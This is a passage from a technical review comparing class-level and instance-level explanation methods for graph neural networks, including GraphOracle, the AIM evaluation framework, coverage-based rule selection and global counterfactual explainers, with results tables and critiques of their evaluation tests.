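To find out how much the concepts reveal, Magister and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the true label from them.

| Dataset | All subgraph concepts | Subgraph concepts and importance scores | SCN's accuracy |
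|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 61.6% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Grid-House | 57.4% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| House-Colour | 50.4% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Mutagenicity | 56.6% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Reddit-Binary | 59.4% | 88.6% | 91.2% |

On Mutagenicity, the subgraph concepts barely improve on always guessing "mutagenic", which would be right 55.4% of the time. SCN computes the importance scores from the subgraphs' vectors, so the vectors must contain the missing information in some form, but the decision tree couldn't recover it from the concepts.

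The scores are hard to interpret. In one House-Colour graph, the green house that determines the class has a score of 0.03, the lowest of the graph's four subgraphs. In a Grid-House graph, the subgraph with the planted motifs has the highest score, 0.76, but the others range from 0.55 to 0.74. Magister and colleagues explain that nothing in SCN requires a high score to mean high importance. A chemist would need to examine the final layer to learn what a score means for the prediction.

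In *From GNNs to Trees*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also train a GNN to produce its own explanations at several scales. Their model repeatedly merges nodes into larger units and selects a path through a tree of the resulting graphs. For a protein, the scales might correspond to chemical groups, amino acids and the whole molecule. But every graph on the path represents the same protein, so these are instance-level explanations at different resolutions.

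### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between levels is weak evidence if training would have produced it anyway. Magister and colleagues measured how often nodes with the same concept join the same cluster across graphs. SCN scored 0.73 on Mutagenicity, while a comparison model using DiffPool, an older clustering method, scored a perfect 1.00 on every dataset. On Grid-House, the DiffPool model's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. It made little use of most of its clusters and sometimes put every node in the same one, which guarantees perfect consistency.

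A model can also be accurate and consistent while its explanations are false. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, illustrate this with graphs that are positive if they have more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which do not affect the label.

A self-explainable GNN typically has a selector, which picks an explanation, and a classifier, which predicts the class from that explanation. In this example, the selector could count the red and blue nodes, then return the violet node for positive graphs and the green node for negative ones. The classifier would learn that violet means positive. Every prediction would be correct, and every positive graph would have the same explanation. A class-level summary of those explanations would also be "violet node", so the two levels would agree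 perfectly even though neither includes the red and blue nodes, on which the model's decision entirely depends.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing designs can achieve the best possible accuracy with such explanations, under some assumptions about the selector and the data. Even swapping the colours' roles would not change any prediction.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They first trained GNNs to give irrelevant explanations that they had chosen. On MUTAG, this changed the accuracy of three designs by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the GNNs' explanations closely matched the chosen ones, with F1 scores of at least 0.92. They then trained the same designs normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. One of them, SMGNN, highlighted the green and violet nodes while classifying 98.9% of the coloured graphs correctly. On images of digits,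 SMGNN highlighted the background, but another design, GSAT, correctly picked out the digit.

Fidelity scores don't reliably detect the problem. A test based on fidelity minus rejected only 12% to 32% of the deliberately false explanations on the coloured graphs, depending on the design. Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader test, EST, which adds different parts of the input back to the explanation and checks whether the prediction ever changes. EST rejected 48% to 49% of the false explanations on the coloured graphs and 94% to 97% on MUTAG. It may also reject faithful explanations, because some of the graphs it creates are unlike any in the training data.

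Checking the violet node as a rule would expose it, but comparing the levels wouldn't. Every graph contains a violet node, so the rule "contains violet" covers all the negative graphs as well as all the positive ones. Its precision is therefore no higher than the share of graphs that the GNN classifies as positive.

Some kinds of agreement are more informative. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, run a self-explainable GNN a second time on its own explanation. On BA-2Motifs, the edges whose scores changed were mostly outside the planted motif. Tai and colleagues use this to correct the original score $m$:

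$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\,m\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the edge's score between the two runs and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks above the first. The correction consistently improved explanations across the tested designs and datasets.

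A stable explanation can still be false. In the coloured graphs, the selector returns the green node whenever there are at least as many red nodes as blue. A graph containing only the green node has zero of each, so a second run on it would return green again. All the false explanations for negative graphs would therefore pass the stability test.

ReFine and GVEX avoid this failure because they explain a GNN that is already trained, so the GNN can't learn a code for passing information to the explainer. But the agreement between their two levels of explanation is also partly built in. ReFine's contrastive loss rewards similar masks within a class, even if the GNN predicts that class for two different reasons, and GVEX requires its patterns to cover its subgraphs.

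A better test would change one level and observe the other. If a model uses a class concept, altering that concept should alter the explanations of individual inputs, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) found that it often makes little difference. For a post-hoc explainer, one could compute the levels separately, for example with GNNExplainer for single molecules and GNNInterpreter for the class. Neither method is designed to match the other, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

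## Whether class explanations hold for individual predictions

A class explanation such as "the GNN relies on nitro groups" covers thousands of predictions. It might describe what the model does with each molecule, or it might look right to a chemist but have little to do with how the model reaches any particular answer. ReFine's ablation suggested that knowledge of a class helps to explain its members, but that doesn't mean the same explanation applies to every member.

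If a model relies on a class explanation, removing it should change the model's predictions. It should also change the explanations of single inputs, since these are meant to describe the same predictions. GraphOracle, a self-explainable GNN from 2025, includes a test of the predictions, and AIM, an evaluation framework from 2026, tests the explanations of single inputs.

### GraphOracle: a weight for every subgraph

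Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, start from a gap in the work on ProtGNN and PGIB. Both models learn prototypes for each class, but the experiments on them covered only explanations of single inputs. Nobody had checked whether the prototypes were true of the class. GraphOracle, their own model, works as follows:

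1. In each batch of graphs, start random walks of nine or ten steps from the nodes with the most neighbours. Keep the piece of graph that each walk visits.
2. Use one GNN to turn every whole graph $G$ and every subgraph $S_j$ into vectors $z_G$ and $z_{S_j}$.
3. Measure how close each graph is to each subgraph:

$$\psi(G, S_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_{S_j} \rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

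4. Pass the list of similarities through a few ordinary network layers, usually two, to get a score for each class.
5. Read the explanation from the last layer's weights. The weight $w_{cj}$ is supposed to measure how much class $c$ depends on subgraph $j$, and the subgraphs with the highest weights explain the class.

With $\theta = 1$, as in the experiments, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.61 and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.01.

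Training combines two losses, $\lambda L_{\text{clas}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reg}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.85 and 0.99. $L_{\text{clas}}$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises uncertain predictions when the model classifies the subgraphs themselves. This penalty favours subgraphs that clearly indicate one class, and it raised fidelity on the six datasets in the study.

GraphOracle avoids the tree search that makes ProtGNN and PGIB slow to train. It ran at least twice as fast as every other class-level method in the comparison.

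### Hiding the heaviest subgraphs

To test the weights, Liu and colleagues rank the subgraphs by how much their weights differ between classes, select the top share, and hide the selected subgraphs' similarities from the later layers. They calculate the overall score, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, from the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one. They test ProtGNN and PGIB the same way, using prototypes instead of subgraphs.

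The table gives the overall score in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The test selects the top half of the subgraphs or prototypes at a sparsity of 0.50, and the top quarter at 0.75. BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, BA-LRP contains random graphs grown in two ways, and HIN is the set of hospital contact networks that GLGExplainer was also tried on.

| Dataset | GraphOracle, 0.50 | GraphOracle, 0.75 | ProtGNN, 0.50 | ProtGNN, 0.75 | PGIB, 0.50 | PGIB, 0.75 |
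|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 32.7 | 32.2 | 0.5 | −3.6 | −21.9 | −21.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 20.9 | 20.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10.2 | −12.7 |
| BACE | 26.2 | 25.7 | 4.3 | −8.2 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 26.5 | 12.6 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| BA-LRP | 29.6 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −44.0 | −43.9 |
| HIN | 26.7 | 14.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −31.1 | −31.4 |

On MUTAG, ProtGNN's score is negative at five of the six sparsity levels tested, and PGIB's is negative at all six. A negative score means that keeping only the most heavily weighted prototypes harmed the model's predictions more than removing them did.

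At a sparsity of 0.75, the test compares hiding a quarter of the prototypes with hiding the other three quarters, so even a random selection should usually get a negative score. ProtGNN's weights on MUTAG look about as informative as a random choice, not less. GraphOracle's weights are clearly better than random, since hiding its top quarter of subgraphs lowered the probability by 32.4 points, while hiding the other three quarters lowered it by only 0.2.

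On Mutagenicity, hiding the heavier half of ProtGNN's prototypes caused a drop of 0.01 points, and hiding the lighter half caused a drop of 0.09. The prototypes can't all be irrelevant, because the model classified 80.4% of test molecules correctly using only each molecule's similarity to them. More likely, either half is enough by itself, in which case the prototypes are redundant and the low score doesn't show that they misdescribe the class.

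PGIB fails for a different reason. It classifies a molecule using both the prototypes and a vector for the molecule's own important subgraph. On MUTAG, hiding the most heavily weighted prototypes changed the probability by less than two points at any sparsity. Keeping only those prototypes lowered it by about 21.5 points however many were kept, which suggests that this test also hid the molecule's own vector. Liu and colleagues conclude that PGIB's predictions come mainly from the individual subgraph. If so, its prototypes are a poor account of the class.

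A prototype can show the correct motif even when the model has not learned to use it. One of PGIB's top prototypes for BA-2Motifs contains the five-node ring that defines its class, but the PGIB models in this study classified only 54% of the test graphs correctly, barely better than guessing.

### How far to trust the masking test

The mask changes numbers inside the model, not the molecule itself. Step 3 measures whether two vectors are close, not whether a molecule contains a subgraph. A molecule without a nitro group could have a vector near that of a nitro fragment, and masking that similarity would then change its prediction. The class explanation would be faithful to the model's calculation but would mislead a chemist who took it to be about nitro groups.

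Step 5 is also puzzling because, with two layers, the last layer receives hidden units instead of the similarities. Each hidden unit can mix the similarities to every subgraph, and nothing in the printed equations ties hidden unit $j$ to subgraph $j$. The large gap between 32.4 and 0.2 suggests that the ranking is informative anyway, provided that the mask was applied to the similarities. If it was applied to the hidden units, we would learn little about subgraphs from the result.

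The comparison favours GraphOracle in more ordinary ways too. Liu and colleagues tried many settings for their own model, partly to improve its explanations, but mostly ran the others on published defaults. Their ProtGNN reached 78% accuracy on MUTAG, while *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, the paper that introduces AIM, reports 89% for the same design on different splits of the data. Weak training can't fully explain GraphOracle's advantage, since ProtGNN was more accurate than GraphOracle on Mutagenicity (80.4% against 76.1%). The results also contain a copying error. GraphOracle's fidelity plus figures for BA-LRP are identical to those for HIN, and only the HIN figures fit the rest of the results.

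A bigger limitation for judging individual predictions is that every score is an average. An average fall of 32 points could mean a fall of 32 for every molecule, or 64 for half of them and none for the rest, in which case the class explanation would fail for half the class. The MUTAG test set has only about 20 molecules, so a list of the individual changes would have been short and more useful.

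GraphOracle used 100 subgraphs in an example on MUTAG, so the top quarter used in the masking test is 25. A chemist doesn't read that many, and the study's illustration shows only one for each class. The test supports the 25 together but doesn't show how much the top one contributes.

### Post-hoc explainers, by eye and by distance

XGNN and GLGExplainer have no similarities that could be hidden, so Liu and colleagues compare them with GraphOracle only through pictures. GraphOracle's top subgraph for mutagenic molecules contains a nitro group, and its top subgraph for the other class is a carbon chain without one. They count this as a success and the other methods' pictures as failures.

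This is weak evidence on MUTAG, where every molecule is a nitro compound. The pictures are more convincing on BA-2Motifs, because the planted motifs do separate the classes. GraphOracle's top four subgraphs include both the house and the ring, and neither XGNN nor GLGExplainer produces a matching set. But each post-hoc method explains a separately trained GNN, so a bad picture could mean that the explainer failed or that it accurately explained a different model.

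Liu and colleagues left post-hoc methods out of the masking test because finding a pattern inside each graph is NP-hard. That seems too pessimistic for small patterns, since Geng and colleagues searched whole test sets for the subgraphs in their rules and ran out of time on only a few graphs. A better reason, from Saha and Bandyopadhyay, is that generated explanations rarely occur in real graphs, so there is usually nothing to remove.

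They measure distance instead. An explanation covers a graph if their vectors in the GNN are close enough, and coverage is the share of the class that has at least one explanation nearby. They generated ten explanations of MUTAG's mutagenic class with each of three methods:

| Explainer | Average class score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| PAGE | 0.99 | 0.78 |

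The margin of error on coverage is about 0.12, so GNNInterpreter's figure is clearly lower than the others. Its explanations get near-perfect scores from the GNN but are far from most of the molecules they are supposed to explain. Closeness is only a loose test, though. The cut-off is $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the class score can change with distance, so two graphs at that distance could differ in score by as much as 0.5.

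Saha and Bandyopadhyay also found a class that no positive pattern could correctly explain. Their GNN sorted graphs into four classes, each with its own planted shape. For one class, random graphs with no planted shape got higher scores than the correct shape but had much lower coverage. The GNN also assigned a different kind of random graph to this class with high confidence. It had evidently learned to choose the class whenever a graph lacked good evidence for the other three. Although the planted shape lay close to most graphs in the class, it was not the reason for their label.

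### AIM: ten measures, five models

AIM approaches the question from the side of single inputs. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* calls a model's built-in prototypes or patterns its concepts, and checks among other things whether the explanations of single inputs follow from them. AIM has ten measures, all scaled so that 1 is best:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
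| A1, instance accuracy | Overlap between the highlighted nodes and the known explanation |
| A2, class accuracy | Similarity between each known motif and the concept closest to it |
| I1, sufficiency | Whether the prediction stays the same when the explanation stays and each other node has a 50% chance of staying |
| I2, necessity | Whether the prediction changes when the explanation goes and each other node has a 50% chance of staying |
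| I3, robustness to nodes | Whether the explanation survives changes to the features of about 10% of the other nodes |
| I4, robustness to edges | Whether it survives small changes to the other edges |
| I5, consistency | Overlap between the explanations from two runs |
| M1, correctness for nodes | Whether explanations of single inputs change when the concepts' node features change |
| M2, correctness for edges | Whether they change when the concepts' edges change |
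| M3, redundancy | Whether different concepts respond to different graphs |

Overlap here is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. I1 and I2 keep a random part of the graph to reduce the out-of-distribution problem. I3 and I4 count only changes that do not alter the prediction.

The study applies AIM to five models. GIN and GAT have no class-level concepts, so only the measures for single inputs apply to them. ProtGNN has prototypes. The other two, GKNN and KerGNN, are graph kernel networks, which learn small graphs called filters and compare every node's neighbourhood with each filter. KerGNN does this by counting the walks that the neighbourhood and the filter share. The six datasets are BA-2Motifs, BA-MultiShapes, MUTAG, a set of proteins, and two sets of IMDB actor networks.

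Each model needs a way to explain single inputs. The paper tried several and chose mainly by A1, with speed as a tie-breaker. For the kernel networks it introduces SHAPExplainer, which calculates how much each filter contributed to the prediction, using Shapley values, and then divides that contribution among the nodes:

$$w_j = \sum_{i} \phi_i\,\frac{S_{ji}}{z_i}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of filter $i$, $S_{ji}$ is its similarity to the neighbourhood of node $j$, and $z_i$ is its total similarity over all nodes. If a filter contributes 0.6 and one node accounts for a third of the filter's total similarity, that node gets 0.2 from the filter.

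### Two accuracy scores on different scales

Three of the datasets have a known explanation, at least by convention.

| Model | BA-2Motifs, instance | BA-2Motifs, class | BA-MultiShapes, instance | BA-MultiShapes, class | MUTAG, instance | MUTAG, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | none | 0.21 | none | 0.78 | none |
| GAT | 0.26 | none | 0.17 | none | 0.73 | none |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
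| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The two columns for each dataset measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that class explanations are far more accurate, even on the synthetic graphs.

Instance accuracy penalizes extra nodes heavily. A graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif. An explanation that contains the whole motif and five other nodes scores 5/10 = 0.50, about the best result in the table. An explanation that contains the entire graph scores 5/25 = 0.20.

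Class accuracy is much more lenient. It takes the graph edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another), scales it to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracts the result from 1. A five-node ring, the motif of the opposite class, becomes a house when one edge is added. If the distance is divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs, which is one common way to scale it, the ring scores 1 − 1/21 = 0.95 as an explanation of the house class. On that scale, the 0.68 to 0.80 in the table would be poor. The measure also uses the best match among all of a model's concepts, regardless of which class each concept supports.

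The instance scores are probably too high because of how the study chose the number of nodes to highlight. An explainer rates the importance of every node, but researchers must set the cut-off for highlighting. The study used the cut-off that gave the highest instance accuracy, which requires already knowing the correct answer.

Comparisons within one column are safer, and they show that built-in concepts didn't make a model's individual predictions easier to explain. On single inputs, GIN, an ordinary GNN with a post-hoc explainer, did at least about as well as the models with built-in concepts on BA-2Motifs, and close to the best on the other two datasets.

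### Concepts that change while explanations stay put

M1 and M2 test the link between the levels directly. M1 gives each node in a concept a 50% chance of getting random features from the dataset. M2 gives each pair of nodes in a concept a 50% chance of having its edge added if it is missing or removed if it is there. The resulting edges are independent of the original ones, because each pair is equally likely to end up connected or unconnected whether or not it had an edge before.

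Even so, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* reports that the explanations of single inputs often changed little, and suggests that the models may not use their concepts as effectively as intended. It gives the results for M1 to M3 only as a chart and a short description, so it is hard to tell exactly how small the changes were.

The same result could also come from the size of the explanations. If two explanations of a graph each highlight 80% of its nodes, they must overlap by at least 0.6, even if they are unrelated. It could also come from how KerGNN compares graphs. A well-connected node starts more walks, so it may have a high similarity to almost any filter. SHAPExplainer would then keep highlighting the same nodes after the filters had changed, and the fault would lie with the explanations of single inputs.

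AIM doesn't measure whether the predictions changed. If scrambling the concepts ruined a model's accuracy while the same nodes stayed highlighted, the concepts would matter after all, but if accuracy held up, the model would not be using them. Reporting accuracy after scrambling alongside M1 and M2 would do much to distinguish the two possibilities.

The concepts also overlapped heavily according to M3, which compares each pair of concepts by their similarity to the graphs across the whole dataset. If the two similarities rise and fall together, the second concept adds little. (As printed, the formula divides by twice the number of pairs, so a model whose concepts were all identical would still score 0.5.) This overlap fits the odd result for ProtGNN on Mutagenicity, where either half of the prototypes seemed to be enough. But redundancy can't explain the results on M1 and M2, because those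 metrics alter all the concepts at once.

The paper also proposes a model, XGKN, which normalises node features and, for each node, counts only the walks that start there. Its concepts aligned better with its explanations of single inputs than they did in the earlier kernel networks, and its instance accuracy on BA-MultiShapes was 0.31, against 0.10 for KerGNN. The loose connection between levels may therefore be a weakness of particular designs, although XGKN's creators chose the test, as GraphOracle's did.

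### When the yardstick is unreliable

Three results may count against class explanations: PGIB's ring, GNNInterpreter's coverage of 0.41, and AIM's finding that some concepts could be scrambled with little effect on the explanations of single inputs. But the third result uses explanations of single inputs as the standard, and they are a poor standard when they change from one run to the next. AIM found low consistency between runs (I5) for ProtGNN and both kernel networks, especially on the real datasets.

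How serious this is depends on which part of the explanation changes. Suppose two runs both highlight the five nodes of a house motif, and each adds five other nodes at random. If the extra nodes are all different, the overlap is 5/15 = 0.33, although both explanations contain the whole motif. Tai and colleagues found something like this pattern when they ran self-explainable GNNs on the explanations those models had produced. They think that the model attaches a stable signal to the edges its prediction depends on, while the scores of many other edges depend on their surroundings and so change when some edges are weakened.

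When they put heavy pressure on a model to give short explanations, even the previously stable scores of the motif's own edges began to depend on their surroundings, and accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell from around 95–97% to 81%. A single consistency score therefore can't distinguish instability outside the motif, which may be harmless noise, from instability within it, which is a warning about the model. AIM's runs also differ from this experiment. Its description of I5 mentions random initialisation, and if that includes retraining the model, some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models.

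Agreement with a known explanation doesn't show that an instance explanation is faithful to the model either. Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explainable GNNs to highlight what a person would expect to see while relying on other parts of the input as well. Such a model would score well on AIM's instance accuracy. A class explanation that disagreed with its instance explanations might describe the model more accurately.

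In my view the defenders of class explanations have the better of this particular exchange, but it helps them less than they might like.

Showing that the standard of comparison is poor removes one piece of evidence against class explanations but adds none in their favour. PGIB's failure in the masking test is also unaffected, because that test used predictions, not explanations of single inputs.

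The more promising tests avoid the yardstick in the same way. Wang and Shen's experiment with added nitro groups and rule fidelity both depend only on the GNN's predictions. Neither is quite enough to show that a class explanation holds for an individual prediction. In the invented example of 200 molecules, the GNN classifies 60 nitro compounds as mutagenic, and the nitro rule matches all 60 predictions. But some of those molecules might also contain an amine that would have led to the same prediction without the nitro group.

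To find out, the chemist could replace the nitro group in each of the 60 molecules with a hydrogen atom, so that the result is still a plausible molecule, and run the GNN again. If 45 of the predictions changed, the nitro group would be necessary for those 45, and the chemist would have a list of the 15 that need another explanation. Neither GraphOracle's test nor AIM produces such a list.

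## How many explanations a class needs

If the GNN still classifies 15 of the 60 nitro compounds as mutagenic after their nitro group is removed, the class needs at least one more explanation. The second point of disagreement is how many it needs in total. XGNN and GNNInterpreter look for one graph to represent a class, while PAGE, GnnXemplar and the rule-based methods return several explanations. Measuring how much of the class the first explanation covers, and how much each further one adds, can settle part of this disagreement.

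### Choosing the best few

Suppose a method has produced a list of candidate explanations, and candidate $i$ applies to a set $C_i$ of the inputs in the class. A reader has time for only $k$ of them. Choosing the $k$ that together apply to the most inputs is known as the maximum-coverage problem:

$$\max_{|S| \le k} \left|\bigcup_{i \in S} C_i\right|$$

The problem is NP-hard, and even 50 candidates allow more than ten billion sets of ten. The usual shortcut is a greedy method, which first takes the explanation that covers the most inputs, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new inputs. Each input counts only once, so an explanation that would add 25 inputs now will add fewer later if others have covered some of them. An explanation's gain can therefore shrink but never grow as the set gets larger, a property called submodularity.

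The greedy method can miss the best choice. Suppose that explanations B and C cover 45 inputs each, with no overlap, and that A covers 50, half of them from B's set and half from C's. With $k = 2$, the greedy method picks A first, and then either B or C adds only 20 more inputs, for a total of 70. Picking B and C would cover 90.

But it can't do much worse than that. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) includes the standard proof. Let $B^*$ be the number of inputs that the best $k$ explanations cover, and suppose the greedy method has covered $c$ so far. The best $k$ must cover at least $B^* - c$ inputs that the greedy method has not reached, so at least one of them would add $(B^* - c)/k$ or more. The greedy method takes the largest gain available, so each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps the gap is at most

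$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k B^* \le \frac{B^*}{e} \approx 0.37\,B^*$$

The greedy choice therefore reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee is higher for short lists, at 75% for two explanations and 65% for ten. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless P = NP. *GnnXemplar* uses the same greedy steps to choose its nodes. The steps can also be used when the user sets a coverage target and wants the shortest list that meets it.

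The 63% is a share of the most that the same number of candidates could cover, not of the whole class. If the best ten candidates cover only 40% of the class, the guarantee is about 26% of the class.

### Two rules for 100 molecules

In the example of 200 molecules, the nitro rule covers 60 of the 100 that the GNN classifies as mutagenic, and the amine rule covers another 30. These two rules cover 90% of the class, but if the last ten molecules have nothing in common, they need ten more rules.

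Coverage doesn't account for mistakes. The amine rule adds 30 correct cases but also 10 wrong ones, which are molecules that the GNN classifies as harmless. A method that maximised coverage alone would choose the rule "any molecule at all" before nitro, because it covers all 100 mutagens. To avoid this, the score can subtract wrong cases from correct ones. "Any molecule at all" then scores 100 − 100 = 0, nitro scores 60 − 5 = 55, and amine adds 30 − 10 = 20. However, the 63% guarantee no longer holds, because its proof assumes that adding an explanation never lowers the score.

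Explanations also differ in length. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) selects counterfactual rules for nodes, and limits the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. At each step it adds the rule that covers the most new nodes per condition. On its own, this method can choose a set of rules that covers far fewer nodes than possible. With a limit of ten conditions, it picks a one-condition rule that covers two nodes before a ten-condition rule that covers 15, and the longer rule then no longer fits. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a simple fix: compare the result with the best single rule within the limit, and keep whichever covers more. This guarantees half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible coverage.

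### GCFExplainer: a few graphs that many inputs can become

Most measurements of how coverage changes with the number of explanations come from work on counterfactuals. A global counterfactual explanation is a small set of graphs from the other class, chosen so that small edits can turn each of many inputs into one of these graphs and flip its prediction.

Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the idea for GNNs. They argue that separate counterfactuals for thousands of molecules would overload the reader. Their method, GCFExplainer, measures how far an input $G$ is from a counterfactual $C$ by the graph edit distance (GED), divided by the size of the two graphs:

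$$d(G, C) = \frac{\text{GED}(G, C)}{|V_G| + |V_C| + |E_G| + |E_C|}$$

$V$ and $E$ are the nodes and edges of each graph. An edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label. An input is covered if at least one graph in the set lies within a distance $\theta$ of it. The main results use $\theta = 0.1$, which allows up to 12 edits between two molecules with 30 atoms and 31 bonds each.

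The search works as follows:

1. Treat every possible graph as a point on a map, and link two graphs if a single edit turns one into the other. Start from a random input.
2. Move to a neighbouring graph $v$ with a probability proportional to $N(v)\,I(v)$. $N(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$, and $I(v) = p(v)\,[\alpha\,\text{cov}(v) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{gain}(v)]$. Here $p(v)$ is the GNN's probability for the desired class, $\text{cov}(v)$ is the share of inputs within $\theta$ of $v$, and $\text{gain}(v)$ is the share that only $v$ would add to the current candidates.
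3. With a probability of 0.1 at each step, jump back to an input instead. The jump favours inputs with few counterfactuals nearby, so an input with none is about 7.4 times as likely as one with two.
4. After 50,000 steps, keep the most visited graphs that the GNN puts in the desired class, and choose the final $k$ greedily.

Counting visits makes the walk return to a few good graphs in each region of the map, so the candidates are less likely to be near-copies of each other. In an ablation, removing the visit counts lowered coverage on all four datasets. The 63% guarantee applies only to step 4, so it doesn't account for good graphs that the walk never visited.

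A case study on the AIDS dataset, where the classes are molecules active and inactive against HIV, shows the trade-off in sharing an explanation. Two earlier methods found a separate counterfactual for each of four inactive molecules. Each counterfactual was only two edits from its own molecule but more than five from the other inputs. GCFExplainer found one graph within four edits of all four molecules. Its carbon–oxygen bond is in an aldehyde group, where the inputs have ketones or ethers. The chemist reads one graph instead of four, but each molecule needs up to two more edits.

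### From ten explanations to a hundred

Even when several inputs share one counterfactual graph, each may need different edits to reach it. Fournier and Medya (2025) object in *COMRECGC* that this doesn't teach the reader a general change to make. Their method looks for shared edits instead of a shared counterfactual graph. It represents each change by subtracting the input's vector from the counterfactual's, and treats changes with nearly equal differences as a single explanation. On the Mutagenicity dataset, one such explanation is to remove a nitro group.

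The table gives the share of inputs covered. The first row uses real graphs from the desired class, chosen greedily.

| Method | Explanations | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs | 10 | 16.5% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| GCFExplainer | 10 | 27.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| COMRECGC | 10 | 26.1% | 39.4% | 15.2% | 18.0% |
| COMRECGC | 100 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 34.7% | 46.4% |

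Even ten explanations cover less than half of the class on each of these datasets. The gains also diminish quickly. On Mutagenicity, the first ten COMRECGC explanations cover an average of 3.9% of the inputs each, and the next 90 add an average of 0.14% each. COMRECGC's lead on Proteins may be an artefact, because Fournier and Medya loosened $\theta$ to 0.15 for that dataset, while the GCFExplainer figure matches the one Huang and colleagues reported at 0.1.

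*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) generated 50 counterfactuals for each molecule dataset, which covered 60% of the target class on Mutagenicity, 32% on AIDS and 30% on BBBP. On its synthetic dataset, 20 counterfactuals covered only 41% of the target class. Six patterns should describe that class almost completely, because it has only six planted motifs and the GNN classifies 99.6% of the graphs correctly. Coverage is probably low because edit distance compares whole graphs, and each motif is attached to a random network of 5 to 20 nodes unrelated to the label. Two graphs with the same motif can therefore be too far apart to share a counterfactual. The number of explanations a class needs thus depends on the form of the explanations as well as on how many patterns the GNN uses.

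### GCSGNN: shared edits inside the model

A method from November 2026 reports much higher coverage. Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, build the counterfactuals into the GNN. Their model, GCSGNN, turns each graph into a vector $h$ and learns $k$ edits that apply to any such vector. Each edit overwrites a few positions with fixed values:

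$$\hat{h} = (I - MM^T)\,h + Ms$$

$M$ selects the positions and $s$ holds the new values. For example, writing −0.3 and 0.8 into the second and fourth positions turns (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.8).

GCSGNN learns these edits while it learns to classify. One loss, averaged over every edit and every undesired graph, rewards edits that move those graphs into the desired class. Other losses keep the new values similar to those of real graphs in the desired class, penalize edits that duplicate each other, and train a decoder to turn vectors back into graphs. In the evaluation, the decoder turns each edited vector into a graph, and the whole model classifies that graph again. An input counts as covered if at least one edit flips its prediction.

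The table compares GCSGNN with GCFExplainer and with a version of GNNExplainer adapted to produce counterfactuals. "Change" is the average squared difference between the numerical encodings of the original and edited graphs. It grows with the number of edits but isn't an exact count of them, since relabelling one atom alters two numbers in the encoding.

| Dataset | GCSGNN coverage | Change | GNNExplainer coverage | Change | GCFExplainer coverage | Change |
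|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80.28% | 16.31 | 0.00% | none | 2.82% | 8.10 |
| BZR_MD | 93.72% | 15.14 | 67.05% | 19.10 | 10.64% | 5.92 |
| MUTAG | 99.84% | 14.15 | 87.58% | 17.98 | 34.52% | 8.79 |
| CIFAR10 | 85.92% | 21.45 | 63.38% | 110.44 | over 72 hours | none |
| MNIST | 97.80% | 42.63 | 98.49% | 98.13 | over 72 hours | none |

BZR_MD is another set of molecules. For CIFAR10, the task is to change pictures of airplanes so that the model classifies them as birds, and for MNIST it is to turn zeros into ones. GNNExplainer covers slightly more of the zeros, but its changes are more than twice as large (98.13 against 42.63). It also computes a separate change for each digit, and in the published examples it scatters pixels that flip the prediction without making the zero look like a one.

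GCSGNN's MNIST examples share three edits. The first adds a vertical stroke to wide, thick zeros and fades the loop. The second removes more of the loop from medium-width zeros, and the third removes nearly all of it from narrow ones. The edits seem to correspond to groups within the class, although the paper shows only two digits for each.

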